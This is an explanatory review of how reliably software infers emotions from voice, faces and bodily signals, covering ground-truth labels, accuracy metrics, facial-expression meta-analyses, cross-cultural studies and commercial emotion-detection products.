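# How reliably AI systems infer users' inner states from voice and body signals

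## What counts as reading an inner state, and how errors are measured

Emotion recognition means using software to infer what a person is feeling from signals such as facial movements, tone of voice, heart rate or sweat on the skin. Researchers have worked on it since the 1990s, mostly under the name affective computing, and companies now build it into smartwatches, call-centre software and voice assistants. The inner states range from momentary anger to depression that lasts for months. Some products only display the guess, while others use it to pass a caller to a human, change the care they offer, or change how they try to persuade. Nobody has direct access to another person's feelings, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows what the developers compared the guesses with.

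### A crying caller who says nothing is wrong

In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial real-time voice systems, which take in speech and answer in speech during a live call. They used a scene in which a voice assistant, acting as an emergency dispatcher, calls back after a call drops. The caller insists that there is no emergency, but is crying. Following the US emergency-call standard, the researchers expected a good dispatcher to start a public safety response and confirm that the caller is safe.

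The signal here is the sound that reaches the microphone: sobs, uneven breath, a wavering pitch. The perceived emotion is what listeners judge from that sound, and most would call the caller distressed. The felt emotion is what the caller is actually going through, which could be fear of someone in the room, grief over something that happened last week, or relief. The perceived and felt emotions usually match well enough for everyday life, but a terrified person may sound flat, and a tearful one may be in no danger.

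The test involved no felt emotion, since a speech synthesiser produced the caller's voice and a language model wrote most of the lines. Bartelds and colleagues checked the recordings with five human listeners, who heard the intended emotion in every clip that was meant to carry one. The test can therefore show whether a system treats a voice as people would, but not whether it reads feelings. Matching human listeners is arguably a fair standard for a dispatcher, since a human dispatcher also has only the call to go on.

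### Where errors enter between the microphone and the decision

A sensor records a voice or body signal, software condenses the recording into features, a classifier maps the features to a label, and a rule or model turns the label into an action. Errors can occur at every step.

Sensors work best in controlled conditions. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the evidence on faces, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) report that software for coding facial-muscle movements matches expert human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-on, posed pictures. In a 2017 contest on everyday images, with 38 algorithms and a million training pictures, the figure fell below 83%. Both figures measure only how well software detects movements, such as a lowered brow, not how well it interprets them.

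The features a system uses may leave out the signal that matters. Many voice products first turn speech into a transcript and work from the text. This discards most of the prosody (pitch, loudness, rhythm and voice quality), and no later step can recover what the transcript omits. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested one speech recogniser, Whisper, and found that it omitted 35 of 36 second voices on the line, such as a person coaching the caller, and 11 of 13 background sounds.

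A classifier learns from labelled examples of people who may not resemble those it is later used on. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained a speech model on podcasts and then on acted conversations. When they tested it on unscripted monologues, the extra training had reduced agreement between its predictions and speakers' own ratings of how pleasant their feelings were from 0.26 to 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

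Choosing the labels is a design decision that is easy to overlook. A system limited to anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutrality, sadness and surprise has no label for pain, exhaustion or "distress", so someone has to decide which of its labels should count as those states. Someone also has to set a threshold, because most classifiers output probabilities and the product needs a yes or a no.

A system can label a state correctly and still act wrongly. Bartelds and colleagues measured labels and actions separately. Three of their four systems could identify the crying as distress when asked, yet all four ended the call as routine. Mangla likewise finds that most of the leading voice agents' losses occur between hearing and deciding.

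### Four kinds of ground truth

To count a classifier's mistakes, researchers need labels that they treat as correct, called the ground truth. Studies of emotion take these labels from self-reports, observers' ratings, the intended effect of a stimulus, or the instruction given to an actor.

Self-report is the only one of these that aims directly at felt emotion. But people misremember, play down or exaggerate what they feel, and some cannot put it into words, a condition psychologists call alexithymia. Barrett and colleagues add that a person can undergo an emotion without being aware of it. The timing of a self-report seems to matter too. El-Tawil and colleagues compared self-reports with observers' ratings in two speech collections, for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and activation (how calm or excited it is). In one collection, speakers rated themselves while re-watching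 their recordings, and agreement with the observers was 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for activation. In the other, they rated themselves straight after speaking, and the figures were 0.30 and −0.04. The researchers think timing is the likely reason, which makes sense because people watching their own recordings judge themselves partly as an outside observer would. But the first collection was acted and the second was not, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

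Observers' ratings are the most common source of emotion labels. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (2025), a survey, counts 13 datasets that rely on outside observers and 6 that mix methods. The reasons are partly practical. *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) explains that hiring annotators is easier than collecting self-reports, that several annotators can rate the same moment, and that they judge from outward behaviour, much as a model has to. Their ratings capture perceived emotion, and annotators often disagree about it.

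In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) studied 6,902 clips from an Italian collection of acted speech, each with votes from five listeners and a record of the emotion the speaker was told to perform. Individual votes matched that emotion 66.4% of the time. The most common vote for each clip matched it 79.1% of the time, because pooling five people's votes hides much of the individual error. All five listeners agreed on only 1,792 clips, about a quarter. Removing votes that listeners had flagged for poor audio barely improved agreement, so bad recordings were not the main cause of the disagreement.

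When the actor's instruction serves as the label, researchers know exactly which emotion was requested. They can also collect equal numbers of examples of each emotion, which real life does not provide. But the actor may have performed the emotion badly and probably did not feel it. In the Italian collection, listeners' pooled votes matched the instruction 92% of the time for neutral speech but only 67% for fear.

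Researchers can label everyone exposed to a stimulus, such as a frightening film clip or a mild electric shock, with its intended effect. This assumes that the stimulus has that same effect on everyone. *CAST-Phys* (2025), a database of bodily signals recorded without contact sensors, used eighteen videos, two for each of nine combinations of valence and activation, and also asked viewers how they felt. For at least one combination, viewers' valence ratings split between positive and negative, so the average was neutral. Barrett and colleagues point out that a shock might cause irritation or curiosity instead of fear. Researchers can avoid this problem by defining fear as whatever the shock produces, but then they can't learn anything about fear from the experiment.

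An instrument can record skin conductance without anyone's opinion, but deciding that a rise means anger still takes a judgement. To test that judgement, researchers have to know by some other means that the person was angry. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or neural measure that reliably and uniquely identifies an emotion. They conclude that every measure of emotion rests on human inference to some degree, and that what papers call accuracy is often agreement between one set of judgements and another.

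A classifier's score depends on which judgement counts as correct. Giordano and colleagues trained the same kinds of classifier on the same Italian clips to predict either the emotion the actor was told to express or the listeners' most common vote. The best classifiers scored 82.5% on the actor's instruction and 74.6% on the listeners' vote, averaged equally over the seven emotions. A developer could quote either number as "accuracy at recognising emotion", but neither measures what the speakers felt.

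### Categories, dimensions and two theories of emotion

Labels are either categories, which name states such as anger or fear, or dimensions, which place each state on continuous scales. The scales are usually valence and activation (many papers say "arousal"), sometimes with a third for dominance, the sense of being in control. Categories are easier to act on, but dimensions capture degree and don't require raters to fit a mixed state into one category. Anger and fear can score alike on valence and activation, though, because both are unpleasant and excited, and a dispatcher would want to tell them apart. According to El-Tawil and colleagues, activation comes across mainly in the sound of speech and valence more in the words, so a system that works from transcripts should lose more information about activation. According to an article in *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*, both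 formats are too coarse, and people reliably distinguish dozens of emotions in the face, body and voice.

The formats reflect an old disagreement about what emotions are. Basic emotion theories hold that evolution shaped a small set of distinct emotions because each helped with a common threat or need. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) reports consensus among these theorists on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. Each should have characteristic signals and bodily changes. Supporting evidence includes studies in which people in many cultures recognised the same facial expressions, although most of those expressions were posed. Older versions of the theories attribute variation in expressions to outside influences, such as social rules about which feelings to show, while newer ones expect expressions to vary around a typical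 pattern.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that the brain, as part of regulating the body, interprets bodily sensations using concepts learned from past experience, and that this produces emotions. On this account, anger is a category that people apply to varied episodes, with no fixed facial expression, voice or pulse. Supporters cite brain-imaging studies that found no single region specific to fear, anger, disgust or sadness. Defenders of basic emotions have since stopped looking for single regions and instead cite distinct patterns spread across several. The theory also makes claims about how children learn emotion categories, but van Heijst and colleagues knew of no studies that test it in infants.

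Barrett is also the first author of the review of faces, which matters when reading it, though the review sets out to test a popular belief rather than basic emotion theory itself. In a later reply to critics, *Beyond Right and Wrong*, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) suggest that the two camps are partly describing different things, with basic emotion theories describing the body's response to an event and constructed emotion describing how that response feels. If basic emotion theories are right, a detector has a common pattern to find, and better sensors and more data should help. If emotions are constructed, the same sound can belong to different states in different people and situations, and a detector without information about the person and situation will be limited in how accurate it can get.

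### Sensitivity, specificity and what a flag is worth

Suppose an assistant flags some callers as distressed. Its sensitivity is the share of distressed callers it flags, and its specificity is the share of other callers it does not flag. Either number is easy to maximise by itself. For example, a system that flags everybody has perfect sensitivity.

For example, listeners recruited by Bartelds and colleagues judged emotional and neutral versions of three scenes, with crying, frightened and sarcastic callers. Across the three scenes, they reported the emotion in 15 of 15 judgements of the emotional clips and 4 of 15 judgements of the neutral ones. Measured against the intended delivery, their sensitivity was 100% and their specificity was 73%.

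What the dispatcher needs to know is how likely a flagged caller is to be distressed. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on the base rate, meaning how common distress is among the callers. A fraction of all callers equal to sensitivity × base rate is distressed and flagged. Another fraction, (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate), is flagged by mistake. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

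positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Half the clips in the listening test were emotional, so 15 of the 19 flags were right, or 79%. If only one caller in fifty were distressed, the same formula would give about 7% of flags being right. Fifteen judgements are too few to estimate anyone's specificity precisely, but the drop does not depend on the exact figure, because when a state is rare, most flags come from the much larger group of people who are not in it.

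These quantities are easy to confuse. "Angry people often scowl" is a claim about sensitivity, the probability of a scowl given anger. Concluding that a scowling person is angry requires the probability of anger given a scowl. Barrett and colleagues call this step a reverse inference, and an app makes one every time it infers a feeling from a face.

### Scores for several emotions, and for scales

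With more than two labels, papers usually report the macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines the positive predictive value (called precision in machine learning) with the sensitivity (called recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. The macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. If a system answers "neutral" for every one of 100 clips, of which 90 are neutral and 10 are angry, its accuracy is 90%. Its F1 is 0.95 for neutral and 0 for anger, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. *MEDUSA* (2025), which won a 2025 challenge on natural speech, reached a macro-F1 of 0.43. A dispatcher cannot use a macro-F1 to judge how far to trust a "fear" flag, because the score averages over all the emotions and depends on how common each one was in the test set.

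For dimensions, the usual score is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. With two sets of ratings, x and y,

CCC = 2 × covariance(x, y) / [variance(x) + variance(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²]

The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) equals 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and falls to about 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also falls when one set is shifted by a constant amount. If a speaker rates four moments 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a model gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is 0.71. The best system in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (2025) scored 0.68 for activation, 0.64 for valence and 0.50 for dominance against listeners' ratings.

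Emotion researchers call sensitivity "reliability". Elsewhere the word means consistency, and Giordano and colleagues use it for agreement among listeners, so "reliable" means different things when one paper applies it to an expression and another to a label. Barrett and colleagues count rates of 70% to 90%, for both reliability and specificity, as strong evidence that an expression signals an emotion, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. For reliability, most of the evidence on spontaneous facial movements falls in the weak band or below. They also require generalizability, meaning that the rates hold up in other studies, with people from other cultures, and outside the laboratory. Their last requirement is validity, meaning proof that the person was in the state. They write that studies almost never address it, and that the best evidence for it would be a measure of emotion that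 does not depend on anyone's report.

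## Facial movements: how often a scowl means anger

Camera-based emotion software usually relies on the common belief that people scowl when they are angry, smile when they are happy and frown when they are sad. Testing this belief requires measuring how a person's face moved and, separately, what the person felt. Researchers have a fairly good method for measuring facial movement but no comparable method for measuring feeling.

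### Coding movements by hand and by software

The standard method for describing facial movements is the Facial Action Coding System, or FACS, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides facial behaviour into numbered action units, each the visible effect of one muscle or a small group of muscles. Action unit 4 is a lowered brow, and action unit 12 is a pull at the corners of the lips. A coder goes through a video frame by frame and records which units are present. Barrett and colleagues report that coders need many weeks of training and that agreement between experts approaches 0.80 for individual units, so human coding contains some error too.

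FACS describes facial movements and has no code for anger. Researchers who think emotions have typical expressions have proposed a combination of action units for each emotion. A common proposal for anger is a lowered brow, raised upper eyelids, tightened eyelids and tightened lips, which is roughly a scowl. Published proposals differ in the details.

To automate the coding, software finds the face in an image, locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and crops and aligns the picture. A neural network trained on hand-coded images then gives each action unit a score between 0 and 1, and the unit counts as present if its score passes a threshold, often 0.5. Some products use a rule to turn combinations of units into emotion words. Others go straight from the picture to the word, which makes it harder to tell whether a mistake came from detecting the movement or from interpreting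 it.

### Detection outside the laboratory

Accuracy in the 2017 contest on everyday images was below 83%. This overstated how well the systems did, because many facial movements are rare and a system can usually be right by marking them absent. The F1 score was under 0.65.

In *OpenAHBU*, Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026) compare their own free toolkit with five older ones. On everyday photographs, their toolkit reached an F1 of 0.77, against 0.27 to 0.58 for the older ones. On Aff-Wild2, a large collection of everyday video, it reached 0.53, against 0.32 to 0.40. Video still looks difficult, but the contest used different images, so we can't tell from these scores how much the field has improved since 2017.

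The OpenAHBU detector also had an advantage, because it had trained on other parts of the same collections. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *Beyond the Fold* by training a detector on four collections of coded faces and testing it on a fifth, repeating this until each collection had served as the test. The lowered brow is central to a scowl, and the pulled lip corner to a smile.

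| Test collection | Frames with lowered brow | F1, lowered brow | Frames with pulled lip corners | F1, pulled lip corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D | 20% | 0.55 | 56% | 0.86 |
| BP4D+ | 6% | 0.34 | 58% | 0.88 |
| DISFA | 19% | 0.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
| GFT | 4% | 0.11 | 26% | 0.77 |
| UNBC (people in pain) | 2% | 0.10 | 14% | 0.49 |

The detector was much better at smiles than at scowls, and it did worst where a movement was rare. Hinduja and colleagues attribute much of the drop in performance to using a fixed threshold when movements are rare. For raised cheeks in the UNBC recordings, the F1 was 0.42, yet the detector ranked a frame with the movement above a frame without it about 84% of the time. A developer could improve the results somewhat by resetting the threshold for each new setting, but would need hand-coded recordings from that setting.

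Progress on the usual benchmarks is also hard to interpret. Hinduja and colleagues found that changing which people were used for training and which for testing could shift the F1 score for an average action unit by about 0.065 in either direction. On the same benchmark, 17 methods published between 2021 and 2026 all scored between 0.627 and 0.668, so their ranking may be mostly luck. Part of the problem is that these datasets include few people. BP4D and DISFA are laboratory recordings of 41 and 27 people, according to *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* (2026).

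### How often the expected face appears

Even if software detected every facial movement correctly, it could recognize anger from a scowl only when angry people scowled. For evidence on how often people make the expected expressions, Barrett and colleagues relied on a meta-analysis of 131 effect sizes from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. In a typical study, researchers showed people something that should provoke an emotion, such as a short film clip, checked what they felt, and coded their faces. Across anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, the expected facial configuration appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31, with a range from 0.06 to 0.45.

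*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is a later version of the meta-analysis that depends less on what counts as an expression. The average rate at which emotions occurred with their predicted expressions fell to 13% when only complete configurations recorded by FACS coders counted, and was 23% when partial ones also counted. The correlation between emotion and expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

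These figures all measure sensitivity. Barrett and colleagues could not give an overall figure for specificity because most of the studies do not report false positives, meaning how often the same face appeared when people were not feeling the emotion. Without false-positive rates, nobody can calculate from the literature how likely a scowling person is to be angry.

The evidence on smiles suggests that false positives are common. In a Duchenne smile, the lip corners pull up and the cheeks rise, wrinkling the outer corners of the eyes. Many people regard it as the sign of genuine happiness, but people can produce one on purpose when they are not happy, and they often use it to signal affiliation or submission.

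People also often feel an emotion without making the expected face, even when the emotion should be strong. In a field study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 made a Duchenne smile, all of them during a social interaction. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners did. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Some other field studies found the expected expressions, including a 2006 study of judo athletes by David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham, but Barrett and colleagues write that such findings generally do not replicate.

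### Posed faces and professional actors

Posed faces fit the common belief much better than spontaneous ones. Barrett and colleagues compare two studies in which students from several countries posed the face they thought they made for each emotion. The poses matched the proposed configurations moderately to strongly for anger, fear and surprise, but only weakly for disgust and sadness. For spontaneous expressions, Durán and Fernández-Dols found the strongest link for disgust and the weakest for surprise. People seem to share a clear idea of what surprise looks like, but their faces rarely match it when they are surprised.

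Much of the material used to train expression-recognition software is acted. *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* describes DFEW, a standard video dataset of facial expressions, as 16,372 clips from about 1,500 films. A classifier that does well on such clips may have learned how actors show anger to an audience.

Good actors' expressions may be less stereotyped than students', though. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, studied 604 portraits from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given each actor a short scenario to play, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. The researchers asked 839 volunteers to rate the scenarios for 13 emotions without seeing the faces. Three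 experts coded the faces by hand because automated software systematically miscoded some action units.

The researchers then scored how closely each face matched the configuration proposed for its emotion, from 0 for no shared action units to 1 for a perfect match. The median score was below 0.4 for most emotions. It was 0.44 for fear and surprise, 0.50 for happiness, and 0.63 for awe, though only two scenarios fell into the awe category. Actors scowled in about 30% of the portrayals of anger, and about half of all scowls came with scenarios that were not about anger. The result fits the theory of Barrett, one of the researchers, but the 30% is also close to what the meta-analyses found for people who were actually angry.

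Other volunteers rated the faces, either alone or next to their scenarios. Ratings of the face and scenario together correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). The scenario had the larger influence for every emotion except anger, which is slight evidence in favour of the scowl as a sign of anger. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett gives a well-known example, a close-up of Serena Williams's face that changes meaning once the reader learns that she has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

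### What a detected scowl is worth

Because the studies leave out false positives, a calculation of positive predictive value has to assume a rate. Take 1,000 moments in people's lives, with anger present in 15% of them. Suppose that the expected configuration appears in 22% of the angry moments, the average from the meta-analysis, and in 10% of the others, which is an assumption. Then 33 of the 150 angry moments show the configuration, and so do 85 of the 850 others. Software that flagged it without ever making a detection error would raise 118 flags:

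positive predictive value = (0.22 × 0.15) / [(0.22 × 0.15) + (0.10 × 0.85)] = 0.033 / 0.118 ≈ 28%

About seven flags in ten would be wrong, and the software would miss 117 of the 150 angry moments. A flag would still raise the probability of anger from 15% to 28%. That might justify asking someone how they are, but not recording in a personnel file that they were angry.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 10% false positive rate. If the configuration appeared in only 5% of other moments, the positive predictive value would be 44%. If it appeared in 22% of them, a flag would carry no information. The actors study allows a rough check. Volunteers assigned 128 of its 604 scenarios to anger, and actors scowled in 30% of those, or about 38. If the same number of scowls occurred in the other 476 scenarios, the false positive rate was about 8%. With 30% and 8%, and anger again present 15%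 of the time, the positive predictive value is 40%. However, dramatic scenes acted for a photographer are a poor guide to an office or a call centre, where people may scowl for hours while concentrating on work.

Detection errors lower the positive predictive value further. In the original example, if the software catches 80% of real configurations and wrongly reports a configuration in 5% of the remaining faces, the value drops from 28% to 23%.

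### The case for richer expressions

Defenders of basic emotions accept much of this variation. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements corresponds one to one with every experience of an emotion. Ekman and others point to social rules and people's attempts to control their faces to explain it. Keltner, Alan Cowen and others argue that testing six emotions against six fixed configurations is too narrow. They say people have more than 20 expressions, which unfold over time and involve the voice, head and body as well as the face. In their view, researchers need a much wider range of situations to provoke these expressions.

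Researchers also disagree about how to read the meta-analysis. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment on it, argues that the link Durán and Fernández-Dols found is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. It also argues that the link would have been larger if they had included designs that follow the same person across different emotions, and had included studies of amusement in the main analysis of happiness.

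Both sides can be right about the numbers because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.31 is good evidence that emotions and expressions are connected, but it means expression intensity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the emotion measure. That is very little for a product that judges one person at one moment.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) is the best available test of the claim about richer expressions. The researchers collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos of events such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. Viewers chose from 34 emotion words to describe their feelings, and a neural network rated their faces on 30 kinds of expression. The researchers then used the average facial expression for each video to predict the average feeling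 it produced. The correlation between predicted and reported feelings was 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, far above anything in the meta-analysis. Faces predicted 12 distinct dimensions of feeling, twice as many as the traditional six emotions.

These results concern averages, however, and predictions from individual reactions were only modestly accurate. One person's reaction accounted for 14.5% of the variance in the average expression in the United States and 3.1% in Japan. The average face of twenty viewers would therefore be a good guide to how a film clip makes people feel, which is useful to a film studio. An assistant that watches one user has only one face to go on, and averaging that face over time would not obviously help if the user's feelings also change.

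The instructions may also have inflated the link. After some people in pilot studies said they had suppressed their reactions, the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings. The recordings are therefore somewhere between spontaneous and posed. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, work for Hume AI, which sells emotion-measuring software.

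The count of 12 dimensions also needs some caution. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* uses earlier work by Cowen and Keltner with the same videos to show that the number of dimensions researchers find depends heavily on their method. Some of the evidence for richer expressions also concerns perceived rather than felt emotion. For example, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* identifies 28 dimensions of meaning that people see in faces, with broad agreement across cultures on 21 of them.

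A fair criticism of the actors study is that it used still photographs. Le Mau and colleagues could not code the head and eye movements that belong to pride and shame, and they call for work with moving faces. But Cowen and colleagues used moving recordings, and individual faces were still a weak guide. For software, Wu and colleagues report that their best models matched the emotion label on 77% of clips in DFEW, 54% in another collection with the same seven emotions, and 48% in a third with eleven categories.

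Weak laboratory stimuli do not seem to explain why people often fail to make the proposed expressions. The judo winners had a real reason to be happy, yet most did not make the expected smile. When Le Mau and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the 444 most intense scenarios, the faces matched the proposed configurations no better, with an average score of 0.30 compared with 0.32 before. False positives rose, perhaps because the intense scenarios tended to evoke several emotions at once.

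The argument about several channels may well be correct, and the meta-analysis cannot test it because it covers only faces. But if people express anger through the face, voice and posture together, a camera trained on the face captures only part of the expression, so the argument does not help the makers of face-only products. None of these replies includes a false-positive rate from everyday life, which is the number a product would need most.

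### Products and their tests

Developers of commercial emotion software have often treated the link between face and feeling as settled. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) make this point about the developers of several automatic tools in *The emotion–facial expression link*. When Barrett and colleagues wrote their review, Microsoft was selling an Emotion API, which other companies could build into their own products. Its website described the emotions it detected as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Other companies sold systems for monitoring pupils, job applicants and airline passengers.

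In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion detection from its face-analysis service, citing the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are. Existing customers had a year to stop using it. The company kept the option of using the technology in accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, had announced in January 2021 that it no longer analysed applicants' faces, because this added little to analysing what they said. In Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*, Barrett says that under the best conditions such products can probably detect scowling, which may or may not express anger.

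Other commercial systems, including FaceReader and AFFDEX 2.0, remain on the market. Wu and colleagues note that their makers train them on private data and do not publish the code, so outside researchers cannot retrain them or look for the source of an error. OpenAHBU, a free alternative that anyone can now download, has a graphical interface for people who do not program. From a video of a face, it outputs emotion labels and estimates of pain, depression severity and personality traits.

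In the 2026 tests, OpenAHBU's emotion labels matched the reference labels on 93% of images in one collection of everyday photographs and 62% in another. People who looked at the pictures supplied the reference labels, so even the 93% measures agreement about perceived emotion. The pain tests are more informative because their labels record whether the researchers had subjected the person to a painful stimulus. The software correctly distinguished painful from pain-free clips 76% of the time on one laboratory collection and 60% on another, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

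## Differences between cultures, groups and individuals

Unless facial expressions mean the same thing everywhere, a detector trained on people in one country may not work in others, and its error rate in one country is a poor guide to its error rate elsewhere. Most of the early evidence for universal expressions came from the psychologist Paul Ekman's work in New Guinea in the 1960s and 1970s. Barrett and colleagues note that, until 2008, claims that people everywhere recognise the same six emotions in faces rested largely on three articles covering four groups of people.

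### Ekman's stories and the effect of a word list

Ekman worked with the Fore, who lived in the highlands of Papua New Guinea and had seen few Western faces. In the best-known test, he and Wallace Friesen told people a short story about an emotional event and asked them to pick the matching face from a few photographs of posed expressions. The 189 adults and 130 children mostly picked the faces Ekman expected, which Barrett and colleagues rate as strong support for universal recognition.

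In a smaller test in the other direction, Fore people showed how their faces would look if they were in each story. Then 34 American students watched videos of nine of them and chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word for 73% of the happy poses, 68% of the sad ones, 51% of the angry ones and 46% of the disgusted ones. They did no better than chance on surprise (27%) and fear (18%).

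Critics object that in tasks like these, someone who hears a story about anger and has to choose between a scowl and a smile only needs to know that anger is unpleasant. A later experiment with 54 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania tested this by varying the alternatives. The Hadza picked the expected face more often than chance only when the wrong face differed from it in pleasantness. Those with some schooling, or who spoke Swahili, did better than those with little outside contact, so some of the agreement may be learned.

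Giving participants a fixed list of emotion words causes a similar problem. Participants tend to pick words they have not used yet, which raises agreement, and a list without the right word forces them to choose a wrong one. In one experiment, most people labelled a frowning face as afraid because of the words on offer. When people in several countries could write any word they liked, the expected word or a synonym made up only 25% to 49% of answers, depending on the emotion. In typical fixed-list studies, people judging faces from their own culture choose the expected word about 80% of the time. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough because the two kinds of study used different photographs.

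Accounts of the early fieldwork also conflict. Ekman and colleagues published results from the Fore in 1969 and described participants choosing from a fixed list of words. Their co-author Richard Sorenson published a nearly identical pattern of results in 1975 but described participants choosing their own words. It is hard to know now which account is right.

Most emotion classifiers work from a fixed list too, and so did most of the people who labelled their training data.

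### The gasping face in the Trobriand Islands

*The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (Crivelli, Russell and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments conducted in the local language on the Trobriand Islands, about 200 km east of the Papua New Guinea mainland. Most islanders live by gardening and fishing. In the first experiment, 72 children and adolescents looked at six photographs of posed faces. The researchers asked half of them to point to the person who felt a named emotion, and the other half to point to the person with a named intention, such as to threaten. Participants could also say that none of the faces fitted.

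Everyone asked picked the smile for happiness, and 53% picked the pout for sadness. Only 6% picked the scowl for anger, while 56% picked the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers use to represent fear, and 69% picked the same face for threat.

The researchers had not expected this, so they ran a second experiment that did not depend on translating emotion words. They showed four faces to 58 Trobriand and 58 Spanish teenagers and asked which person was about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% the scowl. The Spaniards' most common choice was the scowl, at 47%.

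A security camera that treated a gasping face as fear could therefore misread a threat if Trobrianders make that face when they mean to threaten, but neither experiment tested whether they do. The photographs showed white Westerners, and all the participants were young. The gasping face was also the most common choice for fear in the first experiment, at 39%, so the Trobrianders did not simply see threat in it instead of fear.

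Other researchers were not persuaded. Suttie (2017) reports that the psychologist Jessica Tracy considers the many studies since Ekman's good evidence that something about emotional expression is universal, and that Disa Sauter doubts that the Trobriand results are consistent across studies. Tracy's own study in Burkina Faso found agreement above chance, which Barrett and colleagues describe as strong for happiness, moderate for surprise and disgust, and weak for anger and fear.

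People in rich countries also differ in how often they recognize fear. According to a Penn State textbook, David Matsumoto and Ekman showed eight photographs of fearful faces to Americans and Japanese in 1989. The Americans identified fear 71% of the time and the Japanese 31%, and about half of the Japanese answers were "surprise". The researchers dropped fear from the rest of the study.

All of this evidence concerns how people perceive emotion. To learn whether Trobrianders gasp when frightened, researchers would have to record their faces during frightening events. In 2019 Barrett and colleagues looked for published or unpublished studies that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in a remote society, and found none. Ekman's photographs of Fore daily life come closest, but he assigned the emotions himself from what he knew of each situation. When Trobrianders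 later labelled the same photographs, their answers matched his no more often than chance.

### Expressions in millions of videos

The best evidence for universality now comes from much larger samples. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used two neural networks to compare facial expressions with the situations in which they appeared. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, English-speaking raters in India labelled 186,744 short YouTube clips, and the researchers trained one network on those labels to recognise 16 kinds of expression. The second network sorted videos into 653 contexts, such as weddings, weight lifting or watching fireworks. The researchers then ran both networks on three million videos from 144 countries.

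Each kind of expression tended to appear in particular contexts, and 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 world regions. The people in the videos had not posed for the study, so it avoids one of the main complaints about the older experiments. The result is difficult to explain if expressions are mostly local conventions.

The study did not measure felt emotion, because nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. A smile at a wedding may express joy, but guests also smile to be polite, and politeness would produce the same match between expression and context in every region. The labels also reflect how raters in one country perceived the faces, and those raters chose from a set list, as in the older experiments. People who appear on YouTube have usually seen many other people's videos, so the study cannot separate evolved expressions from ones that spread through global media.

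Researchers have used a similar approach for vocal bursts, which are wordless sounds such as gasps, sighs and laughs. About 4,000 people in China, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela imitated recordings of vocal bursts and judged their meaning. A neural network trained on the imitations found 24 kinds of vocal expression. Brooks, in *Hume AI Publication in Nature Human Behavior*, reports that 79% of the meanings were preserved across the countries. Brooks works for Hume AI, which has a commercial interest in a high figure. The participants were copying sounds, so this study also concerns what people take a sound to mean.

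Words that people shout on impulse seem to vary more. Neuroscience News' *Are Emotional Sounds Universal Across Languages?* reports that expressions of pain, such as "ouch", share similar vowels across languages, but those of joy and disgust show no consistent pattern.

### When feelings are measured too

The 2024 webcam study by Cowen and colleagues includes self-reports, so it can test whether a link between faces and feelings learned in one country holds in another. The researchers trained a model on American expressions and used it to predict what Japanese viewers felt about each video. The correlation between predicted and reported feelings was 0.01, or almost none. A model trained on Japanese expressions reached 0.80.

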